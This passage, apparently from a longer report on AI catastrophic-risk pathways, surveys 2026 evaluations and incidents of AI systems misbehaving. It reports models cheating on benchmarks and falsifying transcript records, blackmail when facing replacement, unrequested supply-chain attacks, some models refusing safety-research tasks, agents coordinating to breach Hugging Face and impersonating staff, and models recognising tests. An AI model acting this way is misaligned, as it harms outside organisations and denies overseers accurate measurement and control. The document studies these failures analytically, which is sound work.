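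An AI system with a misspecified objective can cause a catastrophe without a body if it is connected to something people depend on. The grid agent in the earlier blackout example had no body, and neither would software that failed to maintain a town's water supply. Most accidents also require only such a connection. Robots would add ways for people to get hurt, but a faulty robot usually harms those near it, while a fault in a shared control system can affect a whole region.

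Power-seeking AI systems could gain influence, and perhaps control, through human allies and employees. To keep control permanently if people stopped cooperating, they would need robots or some other workforce that could not refuse. Growth in automated industry is therefore one of the more observable warning signs for this pathway, because governments can count factories and power plants more easily than they can inspect an AI system's goals.

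Structural risks depend on bodies to different degrees. Speeding up a nuclear crisis requires only software and existing weapons. Gradual disempowerment would go much further if machines could also do manual work. If AI replaced accountants and programmers but not nurses, electricians and farmhands, companies and governments would still need millions of people, and that need would protect people's influence. But competition could erode this protection. Binder argues that a country which held back its robot economy would struggle to maintain that restraint while its rivals grew, since physical output is also a source of military power.

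## What controlled tests of AI models show

Researchers test AI models with harmless stand-ins because it would be unsafe to give a model a real chance to seize power, or to give a would-be attacker real help with a weapon. These stand-ins include coding tasks with rules a model could break, fictional companies that plan to replace the model, and imitation computer networks. Some tests measure what a model can do when told to, and others measure what it does without being asked. Ability matters most for misuse, because a person supplies the intent, whereas a catastrophe from misalignment would require a model both able and inclined to do harm.

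### Cheating on tests of skill

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. Task length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

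In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests that METR would grade it with.

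| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't publish the percentage of attempts in which Sol cheated, but the table gives an idea of how common it was. For several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, METR had no attempts left after removing those with cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Cheating on a task doesn't show that a model can do the work, so 270 hours is probably too high. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low.

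The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, ran into the same problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, and puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it afterwards.

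This is specification gaming, but unlike the boat-racing agent, AISI's models had clear rules in plain language and sometimes did things the rules explicitly prohibited. Their behaviour gives less reason to expect that a system which understands instructions will follow them. It does not show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because METR believes the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can change the rate. The cheating METR described also harmed only the measurement.

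### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A badly chosen training signal can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised for code.

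Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the wider misbehaviour, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause, and its apparent purpose seems to have mattered. One explanation is that the model learned to act like an assistant that harms its users. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the training eroded the model's earlier safety training, which would mean that the model lost something instead of learning a new character.

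No company would knowingly train its assistant to sabotage customers' code, but one might accidentally reward cheating that its graders failed to notice. This experiment is a reason to worry about effects beyond the cheating itself. It is weaker evidence for the takeover argument and does little to answer Thorstad's objection, because giving toxic answers falls far short of pursuing power.

### Blackmail in fictional companies

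In 2025 Anthropic tested for more purposeful misbehaviour by giving models from several developers considerable autonomy in invented workplaces and putting an obstacle in the way of their goals. In some scenarios the obstacle was a plan to replace the model. Models from every major provider in the study were at least sometimes willing to do harm, through blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic concluded that this behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. It knew of no such case in real use when it published the results. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account.

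Critics consider scenarios like these contrived. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, one of the Anthropic researchers, describes closing off a model's other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach its goal. He says this did not amount to telling the model to do harm, because the model could always have let the company replace it. His colleague Evan Hubinger argues that the researchers said very prominently that this was a stress test and not normal use, so others bear some of the blame for any misreading.

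Lynch is right that the models had an acceptable way out, and having few alternatives wouldn't excuse a person who committed blackmail to keep a job. But the critics are right that the results don't predict how often models will commit blackmail in real use, because that also depends on how often they face similar situations. If a model commits blackmail in half of such situations, and one in a million real deployments creates one, ten million deployments would produce about five cases of blackmail. If such situations never arose outside the laboratory, there would be none. Anthropic's experiment helps to estimate only how often a model commits blackmail once it is in such a situation.

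AISI has also tested models in a more ordinary setting, as coding assistants inside an AI company with the chance to sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-related tasks. Refusal could slow safety research, but it is much less dangerous than sabotage because researchers can see it and use another model.

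### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 AISI published stronger evidence that a model might exceed its instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulated security exercise without the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. AISI recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise, looking for supply chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's systems depend on.

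GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

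Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's behaviour looks more like giving too much weight to finishing the job than like scheming, because a system trying to hide its plans would have little reason to ask. Astra gained access it was not supposed to have because the access seemed useful, which is power-seeking on a small scale, but nothing in the result suggests that it wanted the access for a long-term purpose of its own.

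OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Part of its evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in the simulation, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, about one in 740. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

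Both results can be right. Everyday coding seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI's exercise did. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Astra may have succeeded in some runs where Sol would have failed even if it was just as likely to try. The average over ordinary tasks better predicts behavior in routine use, but rare situations matter more for catastrophic risk, particularly if a more capable model does greater damage when it misbehaves.

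### Models that recognise a test

AISI's main reservation about its simulation was that Astra might have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model recognizing that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own alignment tests of Astra. METR also observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

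Hiding the signs is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it confined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer system). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The invented comparison below shows how badly this can distort results. The two models misbehave at the same rate when they believe a situation is real, and never when they recognise a test.

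| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour when it thinks the situation is real | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test | 0% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour that the testers observe | 8% | 2% |

Testers would conclude that Model B was four times safer, although the two would be equally dangerous in use. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats an obvious simulation as a game might take risks that it would avoid on a real network. For Astra, nobody knows which effect was larger. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, and has caught other models acting against real people and organisations during a cyber test.

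METR finds it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It credits OpenAI with monitoring its models closely, sharing internal incidents, and not penalising bad intentions in the model's written reasoning, since penalties might teach the model to conceal them. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

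Catching crude misbehaviour is only moderate evidence that a company would catch subtle misbehaviour. In one incident OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If METR is right, good test results are also hard to interpret, because a safer model and a model that hides misbehaviour better would both produce them. Testers would need other evidence to tell the two apart, which METR says requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR thinks that, for now, models' limited ability does more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

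### Novices in a laboratory

Tests of misuse avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can tell a model exactly what they want. The researchers still have to find out whether the model's help makes a difference to a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

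Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI models, but no instruction in the techniques. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

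Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, or about 21 people and nine. AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

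This trial is evidence against the common assumption that, because models do very well on written biology tests, beginners who use them will do much better in the laboratory. It supports the sceptics who said that knowing a recipe is different from carrying it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. Finding no significant difference should lower their confidence in the doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The AI group's slightly worse result would lower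 it a little more.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining all the tasks in a statistical model, though they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. A tenfold improvement in practical skill, as in the earlier invented table about an attacker's chances, would be far outside this range. On this evidence, mid-2025 models probably helped novices modestly at most.

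The trial can't show that the same is true of later models. One of the main obstacles was that the AI models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. People may also get better at using them, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate of the risk. Still, the trial undermined the assumption that higher scores on written tests mean a model will help, so another trial would be much better evidence about newer models than their test scores.

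Other findings point towards more uplift. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach. This conflicts with the trial less than it seems to, because when Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller steps, they found that more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps, even though hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence. A determined attacker would have more time than the trial's eight weeks, but would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

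### Breaking into networks

Attacking a computer network requires no laboratory skills, and AI models' results in tests of this ability have improved very quickly. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

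| Range | Model | Runs solved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
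| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

AISI reported the April result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and solved nine runs between them, the newer one would solve six or more by luck about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, and this is stronger evidence.

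Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to a catastrophe because it involves operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment such as generators and pumps. Nobody defended either network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

To make the test more realistic, AISI gave Zero Energy, another simulated company, much stronger protection and did not deliberately plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that an unrelated technical problem cut short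 GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000, though real networks would differ from the simulation and from each other.

The models also had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a setup error that gave them more initial access than AISI intended, a standard Windows protection that AISI had turned off for technical reasons, and the lack of any human or AI team to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on cyber defence, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones,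 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The models in the Zero Energy tests also ran without their usual safeguards, so the results show what they could do for someone who got past those safeguards, not what they would do for any customer. Safeguards make misuse harder. The British government said in December 2025 that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But the specialists still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

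Open-weight models add to the risk because anyone can download and modify them, so their developers can't enforce safeguards after release. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, the abilities in the table will be available without a company's supervision within about half a year of first appearing. Defenders would have roughly that long to find and fix the weaknesses that models with these abilities could exploit.

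### Changing people's minds

Persuasion matters to several pathways. A would-be dictator could use it to win support, and an AI without a body would need it to get people to act on its behalf. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

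In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them, and had a financial stake in the result. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead, but the AI remained more persuasive.

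The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its usual replies averaged almost 300 words and arrived in under a second, while a human debater took about a minute and a half to write some 50 words. The AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under the restrictions. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The AI's advantage could therefore still do harm, since it can produce false claims as quickly as true ones.

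AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI, and from 7.3 to almost nothing for human persuaders. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues no longer detected an effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. People who talk to a chatbot every day might be affected more, but the study didn't test that.

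The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in a political conversation, which many voters would not do. Nobody asked them to break the law, hand over a password or help an AI system escape its operators. People might resist such requests much more strongly than a request for part of a £1 bonus. The study makes it more plausible that AI could shift public opinion at scale, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI could recruit the loyal helpers a takeover would need.

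### Pathways that rarely reach the laboratory

Accidents and structural risks have received much less testing of this kind. By late October 2026, AISI had published dozens of posts about cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, persuasion and misaligned behaviour. Its work closest to structural risk included a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity and an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use. Researchers can use these studies to measure how quickly people are handing work over to AI, but not whether people could take it back.

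This is partly because most experiments examine one model in one setting, while a serious accident may involve several systems that all work as designed, as in the flash crash. Researchers could simulate some of these cases, for example by having copies of one model run neighbouring parts of a mock power grid and feeding them all the same misleading data. AISI's test of Astra accidentally included a small failure of this type. In its reasoning, the model treated an automated reply as permission to attack, though the reply was meant only to keep the exercise moving.

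Competition between developers and a gradual loss of human influence are much harder to reproduce in a test. A researcher can ask a model to play a company in a race, but its choices would be poor evidence of what directors do under pressure from investors and rivals. An experiment also can't run for the decades that gradual disempowerment might take. Most of the evidence about these pathways has to come from outside the laboratory.

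## What incidents have shown so far

AI agents have already broken into real companies' computers, although no known incident has come close to a global catastrophe. Incidents are most useful for showing which faults have combined to cause harm outside a laboratory. In the best documented one, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

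### How a cyber test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to its technical report, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other.

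Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

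Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited in the required way. The benchmark included these tasks by mistake. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which helps on hard problems but can do harm when a problem has no solution.

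### A check that did not exist

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained improperly. They attacked an outside company largely to learn how to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

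Wijk and colleagues looked at the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in getting infrastructure or login credentials more generally. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to inspect its classifications carefully.

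OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions, as did early press coverage. Both accounts describe specification gaming, but learning to fool the scorer is more worrying than copying an answer, because it can let an agent cheat on every task instead of just one. Developers may then trust meaningless scores.

OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Over part of a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. Training faults similar to the bad reward that made the boat-racing agent behave strangely in a game may therefore have contributed to an attack on another company. But OpenAI reached this conclusion by reviewing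 its own records, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Training a similar model without the faulty rewards would be a better test.

The agents understood what the task allowed. They often wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

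### Warnings that did not stop the run

The failed isolation was an accident in that nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to get out, but staff had noticed signs of trouble long before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy activity by agents crashed the internal service they were using to communicate, and the next day investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

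According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

This partly fits Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems, since a service meant for installing software had become a meeting place for agents. But Perrow was concerned with interactions that nobody anticipates, and OpenAI had seen this one more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions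 and software it uses in its coding product also cut the rate of such behaviour by more than 99%. OpenAI has a reason to show that the problem is fixable, but these results make it plausible that ordinary precautions would have prevented this attack.

Commercial pressure might explain why OpenAI did not take those precautions, but the evidence for it is weak. OpenAI does not list it as a cause, and its agreement with the investigators excluded questions about the company's safeguards. Restarting the evaluations two days after discovering the compromise looks hasty, but staff may have believed that the rebuilt service was safe. One commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack at small to moderate cost and concludes that its culture must be broken, but this infers the cause from the outcome. To establish that commercial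 pressure was a cause, investigators would need to know who wanted the evaluations restarted and why.

### Access without a lasting aim

The agents did acquire power in a limited sense. They took over accounts and servers because these might help with their tasks, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on its own systems.

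The agents showed little sign of wanting lasting control. One that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the rest of the group could learn about the scorer. Omohundro's chess robot would not have done this, but many of these agents already expected to fail, so they had little to lose, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". A group can pursue a goal for a long time even if its members don't protect themselves.

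Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or study the days after 13 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's own systems. The lack of evidence that the agents wanted to keep power is therefore only mildly reassuring.

The agents' attempts at concealment are more troubling. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, so this is not clear evidence of scheming. But a false record could mislead people as well as the scorer. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile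 with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless it meant different logs.

The attack also bears on the hope that well-behaved AI systems would restrain the others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined in. They were nearly all copies of one model, so their choices were far from independent. A mix of models from different developers might have behaved differently.

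### Other incidents

The clearest case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. We can't tell from the campaign how much Claude added to the group's abilities, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

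In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If a model is told to attack a practice target and mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, the breach is mainly an accident of set-up. If it realises that the company is real and carries on, the case is closer to the attack on Hugging Face. AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its own runs. The testers' containment had failed, but the models had also gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

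Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the target as a national healthcare database and reports that the incident came to light in September. The agent had been assigned research, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to cyber tests.

Two further incidents happened in October. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark they had been asked about. Some posed as its staff. When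 the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

This incident strengthens the case that impossible tasks and persistence were important causes of the Hugging Face attack, because the same combination led to similar behaviour at another organisation, apparently with another company's model. The incident is less informative about what agents do under ordinary instructions, because it involved an instruction never to give up. Giving the same instruction to agents with a solvable task would help separate its effect from that of the impossible task.

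The other October incident involved ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security weaknesses. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing it when it left its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. The data included names, telephone numbers and details of sales and support conversations. WorkOS confirmed that the first access was on 25 October, but nobody noticed until five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a system. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and reported deleting the data. WorkOS has not disclosed how the tool got out, and Origo notes that the case does not show an AI forming goals of its own.

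| Incident | Main pathway | Also present | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Specification gaming | Accident; temporary gain of access | Whether commercial pressure contributed |
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Misuse | – | How much uplift the AI gave |
| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed July 2026 | Accident | Unauthorised access | Whether the models knew the targets were real |
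| AISI's 19 live-internet actions | Misalignment | Accident | Whether the models understood the limits |
| Australian government portal | Misalignment | Unauthorised access | Why the agent went beyond its research task |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Specification gaming | Accident; impersonation | Which model took part |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Accident | Unauthorised access | How the tool left its test environment |

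Most of these incidents involved more than one pathway. In the Hugging Face attack, specification gaming led agents to look for a way out, and the failed isolation let them find one. Removing either cause might have prevented the harm.

In all seven incidents, AI systems also reached real computer systems without a robot. That supports the argument that an AI doesn't need a body to do damage, at least to computers and the people whose data they hold. None of the incidents caused mass casualties, and none showed an AI system trying to keep lasting control over people. Most came from tests in which developers had given agents hacking skills and tools, with fewer safeguards than usual. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how the dangers from pathogens, nuclear crises or a gradual loss of human influence compare with those from cyber incidents. Those other dangers could be serious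 even though they have produced no similar incidents so far.

### What the databases count

Several organisations now keep lists of such incidents. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live dashboard that sorts incidents by AI company, agent, technique and means of entry. These categories help defenders, but they don't distinguish incidents caused by a misspecified objective from accidents, because the same technique could appear in either.

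Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, has compiled another list. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that it contained 59 public incidents as of 30 October 2026, all from between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month. In each, an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended, so the list excludes deliberate campaigns like GTG-1002.

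Half of the disclosures came more than 70 days after the first action in the incident. If that delay is typical, a list compiled on 30 October would miss at least half of the incidents that began after 21 August, so an apparent fall in recent months would be weak evidence of a real one. The true delay is probably longer, since the median leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Only about 14 of the disclosures (24%) fully explained the root cause, and about seven (12%) gave the exact model and version, so for most incidents on the list, outsiders can't reliably tell which pathway was involved.

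The true number could be far higher. ITPro mentions reports that tens of thousands of agent-related breaches could be under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even 10,000 would be about 170 times the number on Manifold's list, though many might be minor, and the two sources may not count the same things. A list could also count the Hugging Face attack as one incident or as 700. Public databases do not record how many agents ran without causing trouble, which researchers would need to know to calculate how often agents misbehave.

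Companies also influence what outsiders learn about the incidents they do disclose. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the independent investigation to particular dates. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw were from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future affected some of their drafting decisions.

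A LessWrong reader of their report, which appears there as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would address the cause. Such work could take weeks or months.

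### Warning sign or engineering failure

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a person had committed them. On this reading, the important fact is that hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something they knew was out of bounds. A more capable group of agents might later put the same effort into deceiving people instead of a scorer.

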